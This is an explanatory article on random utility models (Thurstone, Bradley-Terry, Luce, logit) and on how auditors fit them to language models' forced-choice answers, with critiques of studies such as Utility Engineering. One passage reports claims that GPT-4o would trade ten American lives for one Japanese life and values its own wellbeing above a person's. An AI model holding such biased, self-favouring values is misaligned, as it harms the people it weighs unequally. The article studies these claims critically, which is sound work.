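# Random utility models as tools for auditing AI systems

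## Choice data, language models and the idea of random utility

A random utility model is a mathematical model of choice. It assigns each option a number, called its utility, adds a random term to that number, and assumes that the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Because the random term varies, the same chooser can pick differently when given the same options again, and the model predicts how often each option will be picked. Psychologists devised such models to measure perception and attitudes, and economists adopted them to forecast demand. More recently, people who audit AI systems by testing them from outside for values, biases or quality have begun fitting the same models to the answers of language models.

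An auditor might ask a language model whom to save when a car with failed brakes will hit either an athlete or an executive. Suppose the auditor asks this twenty times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the model chooses to save the athlete fourteen times and the executive six. What can the auditor conclude?

Fourteen answers out of twenty in favour of athletes is weak evidence of a lean towards them, since a fair coin tossed twenty times lands heads at least fourteen times in about 6 per cent of trials. A split of 140 to 60 over two hundred questions would establish that there is a lean, but its meaning would still be open. The model might have one ranking blurred by noise, or two conflicting rankings that each guide some of its answers, or its answers might depend on which person the prompt lists first. Random utility models let an auditor state these possibilities precisely enough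 to test them against one another.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text in units called tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given all the text so far, it computes one raw number for every token in its vocabulary, the token score. (Engineers say "logit", which in statistics is the name of a model.) The softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities:

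P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here u(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Under this formula, the log-odds of two tokens (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. Suppose the letter that stands for the athlete scores 0.85 higher than the letter for the executive, and no other token has a realistic chance. At temperature 1, the athlete's letter comes up 70 per cent of the time. The same scores give about 85 per cent at temperature 0.5 and about 60 per cent at temperature 2, so an auditor needs to know the temperature to calculate the score gap from a choice frequency. At temperatures close to zero, the athlete's letter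 comes up every time, and twenty identical answers show the auditor which score is higher but not by how much.

Top-p sampling also affects the choices a model makes, because it discards the least likely tokens before the draw. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured the attitudes of twelve models to financial risk with top-p sampling switched off and the temperature fixed at 1. Seven of the twelve were open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. For these, Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the answer letters directly after a single pass through the network, so they did not need to repeat any questions. Developers of proprietary models usually hide the scores, so an auditor has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. This gives an imprecise estimate unless the number of draws is large. With a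 true probability of 70 per cent, twenty draws give a standard error of about ten percentage points.

### Forced choice and the table it produces

This is simplest when the whole answer is one token, which auditors arrange through the prompt. In a forced choice, the respondent must pick one option from the menu and cannot answer "neither" or "equal". In *Utility Engineering*, which several later audits build on, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and told them to respond only "A" or "B". Earlier researchers had given language models political compass tests and personality inventories written for humans. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), researchers adopted forced pairwise choice to address the shortcomings of those instruments. A single letter is easy to count and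 leaves little room for hedging.

The economist Kenneth Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, lists three conditions that a set of options must meet before discrete choice analysis applies: the options exclude one another, there are finitely many, and together they cover everything the chooser could do. Limiting a model to two letters meets the last condition only because the auditor rules out every other response. In Buchanan and Foster's data, one model, Llama 3.1 70B, put roughly a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the permitted letters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that models often refuse hard ethical comparisons or state that they are picking at random. An auditor who discards such answers and tabulates the rest learns only how the model chooses when it does choose between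 the options.

Chawla and colleagues drew fifty characters from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit, and put every pair of them to seven language models. That makes 1,225 pairs, each in four wordings and in both orders, with several samples of each version. The product of such a design is a table of choice frequencies. With three people and twenty questions per pair it might look like this (the counts are invented):

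| Saved (row) over (column) | Athlete | Executive | Pensioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | – | 14 | 17 |
| Executive | 6 | – | 14 |
| Pensioner | 3 | 6 | – |

The athlete's row shows fourteen wins in twenty questions against the executive and seventeen in twenty against the pensioner. Each pair of mirrored cells adds up to twenty, so the table holds three independent numbers. Auditors commonly pool both presentation orders into one cell, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

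### The general model

A random utility model explains such a table by writing the utility of option i as

U(i) = V(i) + ε(i)

where V(i) is the systematic part and ε(i) the error. On each occasion the errors take some value, and the chooser takes the option whose realised utility U is highest. The probability of choosing i is therefore the probability that V(i) − V(j) exceeds ε(j) − ε(i) for every other option j on the menu. Only differences in V enter. Add ten to every V and no choice changes; multiply every V and every error by the same positive number and, again, no choice changes. Utility, in Train's words, "has no natural level or scale", and a report that some outcome has a utility of 1.7 means nothing until one knows what the zero and the unit are.

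Suppose each person in the invented table has one fixed V and the error has the distribution that the softmax rule implies. Odds of 14 to 6 have a natural logarithm of about 0.85, and odds of 17 to 3 about 1.7. With the pensioner set at 0, values of 0.85 for the executive and 1.7 for the athlete reproduce all three frequencies. Because two values are enough to fit three frequencies, an auditor who had seen only the two closer contests could have predicted the third.

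If the pensioner had beaten the athlete and the other two results had stayed the same, the three preferences would have formed a cycle, and no fixed values could have reproduced the table. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model chose to sacrifice the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

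Such a circle refutes a single-utility model, the narrow kind of random utility model that gives each option one fixed score and adds independent, identically distributed noise. The general definition also allows errors to be correlated across options, or V itself to change from occasion to occasion, as if the chooser switched among several rankings. The literature uses the term inconsistently. Chawla and colleagues reserve "random utility model" for the narrow kind and present a mixture of rankings as the alternative, but in the economists' wider sense the mixture is a random utility model too. A claim that random utility has failed for language models may therefore mean only that one fixed score per option was not enough to describe their choices.

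For Train, the error term ε stands for everything that influences the choice but that the researcher doesn't observe. A commuter's ε might include a sore knee. The observed and unobserved factors together fully determine the choice. In a language model, however, part of the error is actually random, because the sampling software draws random numbers. Buchanan and Foster prove that the softmax rule is exactly a random utility model, with τ as the size of the noise.

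In open-weight models, an auditor can read the score of the letter "A" in a particular prompt. Buchanan and Foster argue that such token scores make systematic utility, which economists must normally infer, observable. But deriving the utility of the option that "A" stands for requires assuming that scores are a fixed multiple of utility plus a constant common to the whole prompt. Their own control shows that this assumption can fail badly. When both options were the same portfolio, scores that depended only on the portfolios would have split the probability evenly, yet Gemma 4 31B put practically all of it on one letter. Buchanan and Foster correct for this by asking in both orders and taking half the difference, which is sensible if the bonus for position is constant. The auditor therefore observes prompts, settings, choices and sometimes token scores, but must still infer V, even when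 the scores are available.

### Three meanings of "utility"

Even if the inference is sound and the athlete's 1.7 is a good estimate, people may disagree about what it estimates. One person may take it only to summarise the table and predict further choices of the same sort. Another may take it to measure a stable disposition in the system to favour athletes, which would appear under other wordings and in other tasks. A third may take it to show that the system values athletes' lives more highly, in roughly the way a person values things.

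For decades, philosophers of economics have debated what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences merely redescribe behaviour, and defend the rival view that they are real phenomena on a par with electrons. Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both views and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes.

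For an auditor, the practical difference between these meanings is the evidence each requires. A summary has to predict choices that were not used in the fitting, which is a fairly easy test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 sets of fitted utilities cleared a threshold of 85 per cent accuracy on such choices. A disposition has to persist when the method changes. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings, forced choices and spontaneous text, and found that the relation between what a model endorsed and what it chose held up across different sets of situations in only ten of 17 usable model configurations. To say that a model values an outcome, an auditor would at least want to see its behaviour change when that outcome is at stake. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this by telling models that a sponsor would fund an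 outcome of high or low fitted utility if their piece of work won a competition, and it reports a gap between utility and behaviour.

Later claims shift between the three meanings, often within a page. Mazeika and colleagues begin with a fitted model and treat a good fit as a sign of coherent preferences. They then call these preferences "value systems", and in their case studies they write that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They also offer evidence beyond the fit. For example, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60 per cent of the time in free-text answers. That is some evidence of a disposition, but it falls well short of evidence of selfishness. Chawla and colleagues are more careful, and say that models behave *as if* orderings generated their choices,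 without making any claim about the mechanism.

Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists define utility as whatever number represents a person's preferences and then, misled by the word, treat it as a measure of that person's good. Kenneth Arrow warned against this as early as 1951. He pointed out that one could replace a utility scale by its square, adjust the description of behaviour to match, and still account for behaviour equally well, so the scale has no special ethical standing.

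### The AI system as chooser and as option

In the audits so far, the AI system chooses, and V is assigned to outcomes, people or products. This work has spread well beyond moral dilemmas. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) uses U = V + ε to frame the study of AI agents that shop for their users. *SUVA*, an auditing framework for delegated decisions, covers how eight language models play economic games.

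In other audits, the AI systems are the options rather than the choosers. People or other language models see answers from two systems and pick the better one. V then describes the AI system, and readers treat it as a measure of quality. Public leaderboards rank systems this way. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, asks students to design such an evaluation and decide whom to query and whether to pool the responses. These decisions matter because the score reflects the judges' taste as much as the system's merit. When the judge is a language model, any bias in its choices, such as favouring the first answer listed, directly affects the scores of the systems it compares.

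### Noise, heterogeneity and context

Three difficulties drove the development of these models: noise, heterogeneity and context effects. Noise is inconsistency in one person's judgments, as when a traveller lifts two suitcases of nearly equal weight and calls the left one heavier today and the right one heavier tomorrow. Heterogeneity is variation between people. If half the commuters on a street always drive and half always take the bus, the even split doesn't describe any individual commuter. A context effect occurs when an option's appeal changes with the other options available. For example, a café may sell as many small coffees as large ones until it introduces a medium at nearly the price of the large, after which the large sells better. Fixed scores with independent errors can represent noise, but heterogeneity requires scores that vary, and context effects undermine the idea that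 an option has a score of its own.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone was the first to deal with noise, in 1927, by supposing that the sensation a stimulus produces varies from moment to moment, following a normal distribution. Jacob Marschak brought the idea into economics in 1960. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) quotes Daniel McFadden's later remark that this only requires interpreting the perceived stimuli as levels of satisfaction. McFadden, who also built on work by the psychologist Duncan Luce, made the theory practical for populations with differing tastes. He tested it on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system around San Francisco before the railway opened. The official forecast gave the railway about 15 per cent of work trips. His team predicted 6.3 per cent, and in 1975 the figure was 6.2. In Access Magazine, he admitted that to some extent they had been "right for the wrong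 reasons", because the fitted model had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and the number who would keep using the bus.

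## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens are in perceived quality. He assumed that an observer forms an impression of a specimen's quality each time he looks at it, and that these impressions vary according to a normal distribution. The mean of the distribution is the specimen's scale value, S. Its standard deviation, σ, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, is larger for more ambiguous specimens. An observer who compares two specimens draws one impression from each distribution and picks the specimen with the larger draw.

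Thurstone did not specify whether the process behind an impression was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because his law does not depend on it. The quality being judged does not need a physical measure either, so the law applies to the excellence of children's drawings as readily as to the heaviness of metal cylinders. Auditors can therefore try it on a language model's choices.

### The formula and its five cases

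The difference between two normal draws also follows a normal distribution, so the probability that option 1 wins is

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and r is the correlation between the two draws within one judgment. Thurstone wrote the law with the gap S₁ − S₂ on the left because he started from observed proportions and looked up the matching x in a table.

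The correlation r matters because the observer sees both specimens at once. An observer in a generous mood may rate both higher than usual, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because when one specimen seems unusually fine, the other looks worse beside it. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, option 1 wins 84 per cent of the time when r is 0.5, 76 per cent when it is 0 and 72 per cent when it is −0.5.

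If every pair had its own r, each new observation would add a new unknown, and nobody could solve the equations. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with different simplifying assumptions.

| Case | Assumptions | Gap S₁ − S₂ | Unknowns for n options |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One observer, many repetitions, the same r for all pairs | x√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) | 2n − 1 |
| II | As Case I, but many observers who each judge every pair once | as Case I | 2n − 1 |
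| III | r = 0 | x√(σ₁² + σ₂²) | 2n − 2 |
| IV | r = 0, and the σs differ only moderately | 0.707x(σ₁ + σ₂) | 2n − 2 |
| V | r = 0, and every σ equals 1 | 1.414x | n − 1 |

Since n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, Case I needs at least five options, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns, and Case III needs at least four. Case II also requires that impressions follow a normal distribution across people. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices".

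Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse scaling, but he used it in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), where each member of a group judged each pair once. Case V is a single-utility model. Case III is more general because it allows some options to be noisier than others.

### What a separate variance for each option does

Suppose one outcome's mean utility is 1 higher than another's, and the two utilities are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the draws then has a standard deviation of √2, and the outcome with the higher mean is chosen with probability Φ(0.707), about 76 per cent. If one of the standard deviations rises to 3, the standard deviation of the difference becomes √10, and the probability falls to Φ(0.316), about 62 per cent. Someone who looked only at the choice frequencies would think the preference had weakened,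 but in the model the means are unchanged and one outcome's utility has become more variable.

Unequal distances can also produce equal frequencies. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, Thurstone illustrated this with three specimens, each with a dispersion one and a half times that of the one before. B beats A in 71 per cent of judgments and C beats B equally often, yet the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B. Case V would make the two distances equal.

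Different variances can make it ambiguous which outcome is "top". Suppose a coffee mug has mean 0, a pet parrot has mean 1, and property rights for AIs have mean 1.5. The first two have a standard deviation of 1 and the third has 3. Property rights have the highest mean and beat the parrot 56 per cent of the time. But they beat the mug only 68 per cent of the time, while the parrot beats it 76 per cent of the time. No single-utility model can produce this pattern. When the draws are normal, the outcome with the higher mean still wins more than half the time, whatever the variances.

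Thurstone later described the dispersion, in *The Measurement of Value* (1959), as the "subjective ambiguity or stability" of a stimulus. Estimating a separate dispersion for each option is worthwhile only if the options differ in this respect, and Thurstone proposed a criterion for choosing between Cases III and V in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932). Some recent audits let the dispersions vary, and others hold them equal. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits 500 items with every standard deviation fixed at 1. Such a model can represent an item's volatility only by moving its mean closer to the middle, so an outcome that a language model rates highly but erratically looks mediocre.

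### What the data determine

A choice frequency depends only on the ratio of the gap between the mean utilities to the standard deviation of the difference. A frequency of 76 per cent therefore fits both a gap of 1 with two standard deviations of 1 and a gap of 2.24 with standard deviations of 1 and 3. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs to compare the same outcome with many others. A volatile outcome has choice frequencies closer to 50 per cent against both better and worse outcomes. For example, an outcome with a standard deviation of 3 is chosen over one two units below it, with a standard deviation of 1, 74 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations were 1, the frequency would be 92 per cent.

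The auditor has to set the zero and the unit of the scale by convention, however many comparisons they collect. Thurstone set one specimen's scale value to 0 and its dispersion to 1. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* centres each set of utilities on a mean of zero. *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, which compares a language model's utilities across different writing tasks, fixes the outcome "no change" at 0 in every task. Centring each task on its own average would have mixed real shifts in utility with shifts in the reference point.

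Unanimous answers are also a problem, because a proportion of 100 per cent corresponds to an infinite x. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to choose between descriptions of how an AI might behave in teaching, ten times per pair. All ten answers agreed in 74 per cent of pairs. A unanimous pair gives only a rough lower limit on the distance between the two descriptions, so most of the information about distances has to come from the less decisive pairs.

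### The method of *Utility Engineering*

In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues applied Case III to 23 language models, 18 of them open-weight. Their 500 outcomes were short texts such as "You receive a pet parrot", ranging from small gifts to an asteroid impact. For each pair, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 in each order and combined the twenty answers into a single proportion. They then modeled each outcome's utility as an independent draw with its own mean and variance, and adjusted these parameters until the predicted proportions came close to the observed ones.

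Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which would have meant about 2.5 million questions per model. Mazeika and colleagues asked about far fewer and let the early answers guide the choice of later pairs:

1. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared twice, and fitted the model.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they looked for those in the closest 10 per cent by fitted mean and also in the 20 per cent whose outcomes had appeared least often so far.
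3. They put up to 500 of these pairs to the language model, refitted, and repeated the search.

According to the later version of the paper, which Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, this produced 8,965 pairs, about 7 per cent of the total, to fit 1,000 parameters. Each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs. Concentrating on close pairs makes sense for the fitting, because comparing a parrot with an asteroid impact gives almost no information about how far apart they are on the scale. Thurstone also wanted to base his scales on stimuli that observers could barely tell apart.

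Mazeika and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence that the resulting utilities reflect coherent preferences. In one test, they used pairs of outcomes left out of the fitting and measured how often the language model's majority choice was the outcome with the higher fitted utility. This accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used as a measure of scale (correlation 0.76). GPT-4o reached 92.0 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated respondent that answered at random.

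Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles. If the majority preference between each pair were random, a quarter of such sets would form a cycle. They write that the probability of a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, but this is hard to reconcile with a figure in the later version, which gives GPT-4o a log probability of cycles of −1.61 without stating the base. That would be about 2.5 per cent in base 10 and about 20 per cent in natural logarithms.

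The researchers looked for evidence inside the networks by training linear probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. The researchers recorded the activations while the network read a single outcome, and tuned the weights to predict that outcome's fitted mean and variance. In the smallest model they probed, Llama 3.2 1B, the predicted utilities reproduced the model's choices little better than chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, they did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This is useful evidence because the probe's input comes from one outcome at a time, so the larger network must already encode something that correlates with its later choices. It does not establish that the network uses this information when it chooses. A probe could probably also perform well by relying on a general representation of how pleasant or unpleasant a text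 is.

The models that Mazeika and colleagues list all date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger systems have since replaced them. Autenrieth has since applied the method to GPT-5.1, asking 102,960 questions in German that covered all 10,296 possible pairs of 144 descriptions. Of 10,000 randomly chosen sets of three descriptions, only 22 formed a cycle.

### Does a good fit show coherent preferences?

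Mazeika and colleagues say that the fit "reflects how coherent the underlying preferences are". Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, discuss the philosophical objection that one can nearly always find some utility function that matches a fixed set of choices. The force of this objection depends on how the auditor measures fit. Revelle, in the documentation for Thurstone scaling software, gives an example with random rankings in which the fit is "practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". His measure compares the squared errors with the squared proportions. Random rankings produce proportions near one half, and a model that treats all options as equal predicts one half, so the errors are small. Accuracy on held-out pairs avoids this problem, as the 50.3 per cent for random answers shows. Mazeika and colleagues are therefore right that GPT-4o's answers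 were far from random.

But a coarse ranking is enough to get close to 92 per cent accuracy. If the 500 outcomes were sorted into five tiers of 100, a ranking that put every outcome in the right tier but guessed the order within tiers would still predict 90 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. Only about a fifth of pairs fall within a tier, and the ranking would get half of those right by chance. Most of the accuracy can therefore come from broad distinctions, such as placing a cure for a disease above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid impact.

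The meaning of an accuracy figure therefore depends on how the auditor picked the test pairs. Mazeika and colleagues chose close pairs for fitting but random pairs for testing, so the adaptive procedure did not make their test harder. The same utilities would probably score much lower on close pairs alone. Autenrieth's 92.79 per cent is not a like-for-like replication, because he measured it on the same pairs he used to fit the model. This probably inflates the figure only a little, since he had 36 pairs per parameter. His choice of descriptions may matter more. For each teaching principle he wrote one description that embodied it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it, which guarantees many easy comparisons.

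Accuracy also tests only part of Thurstone's model. The model always predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will be chosen more often, so a score based on majorities depends only on the order of the means, not on the variances. A model with quite different noise could score just as well. To test the normal distributions or the separate variances, an auditor would have to compare predicted and observed probabilities.

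The variances are worth testing in this way because they can reflect effects that have little to do with noise. Suppose a language model always picks the parrot over the mug under one wording and always picks the mug under another. Neither answer is random, but an auditor who pools the wordings records 50 per cent. The auditor also records 50 per cent when the model answers "A" in both orders, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as expressing indifference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts each unparseable answer as half a vote for each option, so refusals also move proportions towards 50 per cent. If any of these effects occurs when one outcome is compared with many others, the fit gives that outcome a large variance. Its σ then combines the effects of random sampling, position, wording and refusals, which a reader cannot separate using the fitted utilities.

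Mazeika and colleagues checked for wording effects by translating the questions into seven languages, changing the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placing the questions after long software engineering logs. The fitted means of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* made a more substantial change by varying the task in which the model had to choose: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script, or no task at all. The study compared every pair of 50 outcomes for five models and fitted a separate Thurstone model to each task. Rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For Qwen3-30B, the rankings of outcomes about human life had a correlation of only 0.42 between the two most dissimilar tasks. One would expect these results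 if the broad tiers were stable but the order within them was not.

### Making an outcome better

Ajayi and colleagues tested the fine order directly. They took 100 outcomes from the collection Mazeika and colleagues used and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, with one desirable feature increasing at each step. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, twenty times each at temperature 0. A language model should prefer an improved version to a given statement at least as often as it prefers the original outcome to that statement. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for 3,000 curves per model. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of these curves had no reversal.

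A regression on the position in the ladder predicted held-out choices from the same answers with an average AUC of 91.8 per cent (50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect), against 66.4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the positions. When the models compared two versions of one outcome directly, they recognised the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, so they had not misunderstood the ladders. A positive correlation in Thurstone's formula would explain why these direct comparisons were so clear, since whatever affects both versions cancels out, but it would not explain why an improved version should do worse against the same alternative.

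The 59.5 per cent figure needs some care because a single dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. If a chooser obeyed Thurstone's law exactly and its true win rates climbed steadily from 10 to 90 per cent, twenty independent draws per step would still produce a dip by chance more than half the time. Temperature 0 greatly reduces this noise, and Ajayi and colleagues found that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so many of the reversals are probably real responses to the changed text. A flat line also passes the test, which helps models that hardly respond to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on had the best score, 80.1 per cent, but also the smallest share of curves with a statistically detectable upward trend. The lowest score, 10.1 per cent, belongs to a base version of GLM-4.5 that the researchers scored from token probabilities, where exact ties are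 rare and tiny dips count as failures. The percentages are therefore a poor way to rank models, but they show that reversals are common in models whose choices a regression predicts well.

These reversals also did not clearly become rarer with size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7. Ajayi and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Even so, the rise that Mazeika and colleagues found may come mostly from better agreement on the broad order of outcomes, which raises scores on their random test pairs, and much less from improvement in the fine distinctions.

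## Bradley-Terry, Luce's choice axiom and the logit model

Thurstone chose the normal distribution tentatively, and wrote that experimenters might try others. A different distribution leads to a simpler formula, which Ernst Zermelo published in the late 1920s to rate chess players and which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option i a positive strength π(i), and the probability that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength:

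P(i over j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

If V is the natural logarithm of the strength, this becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(i) − V(j))))

and the log-odds of i over j are simply V(i) − V(j). The values of 0, 0.85 and 1.7 that reproduced the invented table of rescues were Bradley-Terry utilities. The matching strengths are 1 for the pensioner, 2.33 for the executive and 5.44 for the athlete.

The formula is equivalent to the rule that odds multiply. If the athlete beats the executive at odds of 7 to 3, and the executive beats the pensioner at 7 to 3, then the athlete must beat the pensioner at 49 to 9, or 84.5 per cent of the time. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that this rule, applied to every set of three options, leads to the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations,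 including his.

### How much the curve matters

Thurstone's Case V gives 85.3 per cent for the same contest. Even an auditor who knew the other two probabilities exactly would need about eight thousand questions on this pair to tell 85.3 from 84.5 with any confidence. A third model, proposed by Dawkins in 1969, in which options have thresholds for triggering a choice, gives 82 per cent. Yellott (1977) reports in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that all three models fitted Dawkins's data very well.

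The table compares Case V's normal curve with a logistic curve stretched to agree with it at a gap of 1.

| Gap in mean utility | Normal | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.9969 |

Both curves rise with the gap, so they nearly always put the options in the same order. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. The curves differ more in the tails. At a gap of 5, the weaker option wins about 2 times in 10,000 under the normal curve and about 31 under the logistic, so one unlikely win by the weaker option distorts a normal fit more. Moving from Case III to Bradley-Terry is a bigger change, because Bradley-Terry has no separate variance for each option.

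### Luce's axiom for longer menus

Bradley-Terry covers only pairs. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that links choices from menus of any size. Let T be a large menu and S a smaller one made from it. Luce's choice axiom is

P(i from S) = P(i from T) / Σ P(k from T)

where the sum runs over the options in S. In other words, removing some options leaves the rest with the same proportions as before. When no probability is 0 or 1, the axiom holds exactly when every option has a strength π(i) such that

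P(i from S) = π(i) / Σ π(k)

With all three people on one menu, the strengths above give the athlete 62 per cent, the executive 27 and the pensioner 11. If the pensioner drops out, the athlete's share is 62/89, which is the original 70 per cent. The odds between two options therefore don't depend on what else is on the menu, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

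### From Gumbel noise to the logit

Luce's axiom concerns observable choices and doesn't mention noise. By 1965 Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley had shown that a random utility model produces it if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, and the proportion of it below x is F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)). The proof is short:

1. Suppose the error of option i takes the value e. Then i wins if the error of every other option j is below V(i) − V(j) + e.
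2. Because the errors are independent, the probability of this is the product of F(V(i) − V(j) + e) over all the other options.
3. Averaging over e, which has density exp(−e)·exp(−exp(−e)), gives the integral of exp(−e)·exp(−K·exp(−e)) over all e, where K is the sum of exp(V(j) − V(i)) over the whole menu, including i itself.
4. Substituting t = exp(−e) reduces this to the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K.

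Hence

P(i) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j))

which is the logit model, with exp(V) as Luce's strength. A race gives the same result. Each option has an alarm that rings after a random waiting time, at an average rate of π(i), and the first to ring wins. An option that rings at twice the rate of another is twice as likely to ring first.

Thompson and Singh offered a psychological reason for the Gumbel distribution in 1967. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, it follows a normal distribution, but if it is the largest of them, it often follows a Gumbel distribution.

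Yellott worked out when Thurstone's approach and Luce's axiom give the same predictions, assuming errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Normal errors never give exactly Luce's predictions, even for pairs. Gumbel errors do, but if the experiment includes only pairs, so do some other distributions. If the experiment also includes menus of three, only Gumbel errors do.

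A mirror-image Gumbel distribution, with its long tail on the left, gives exactly the same probabilities as the logit model for all three pairs of people. When all three are on the menu, though, it gives the athlete 66 per cent, the executive 27 and the pensioner 8, while Luce's axiom gives 62, 27 and 11. An auditor therefore can't work out from pairwise data alone, however plentiful, how a language model will choose from three options.

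Yellott also found a weaker condition that only the Gumbel distribution satisfies. Suppose someone chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then between ten identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the total chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. With normally distributed noise it can change, because the best of ten draws varies less than a single draw, which makes the drink that was already most likely to be chosen even more likely. Among models of this kind, only Gumbel noise guarantees that the chance stays the same.

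### Utility as a weighted sum

McFadden's version of the logit replaces the free score for each option with a weighted sum of its attributes:

V(i) = β₁x₁(i) + β₂x₂(i) + …

For a railway, the attributes might be fare and travel time. The weights are common to all options, so the model can predict choices involving options nobody has yet offered, as McFadden's did for San Francisco. It also needs far fewer numbers. Buchanan and Foster use 170 investment portfolios, which would require 169 free scores in a Bradley-Terry model, but their logit needs only two weights, one for return and one for risk. However, the auditor has to choose the right attributes and combine them correctly.

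An attribute can also describe the comparison itself. In sport, analysts add a term for playing at home, and an auditor can add one for being listed first. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that such terms can be estimated alongside free scores only if they vary between comparisons. An athlete's age is the same in every comparison, so a free score for that athlete includes its effect.

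### Fitting by maximum likelihood

The usual way to estimate the scores is maximum likelihood, which picks the values under which the observed answers would have been most probable. If c(i,j) is the number of times i beat j, the computer maximises

Σ [c(i,j)·ln P(i over j) + c(j,i)·ln P(j over i)]

over all pairs. At the maximum, each option's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. The fit therefore depends only on which pairs the auditor asked about, how often, and each option's total wins.

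As a result, the scores cannot show cycles. Suppose the athlete beats the executive 14 to 6, the executive beats the pensioner 14 to 6, and the pensioner beats the athlete 14 to 6. Each has 20 wins in 40 questions, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. An auditor who reads only the scores would report indifference, although the answers favor one person in every pair. The auditor can detect the cycle only by comparing the predicted frequencies with the observed ones.

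The method also assumes that the answers are independent, which is not the case when researchers collect rankings and break them into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) mentions that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, did this with people's rankings of its responses. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and treating them as six separate answers rather than one judgment makes the scores look more certain than they are. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of logit choices, first from the whole menu and then from whatever remains.

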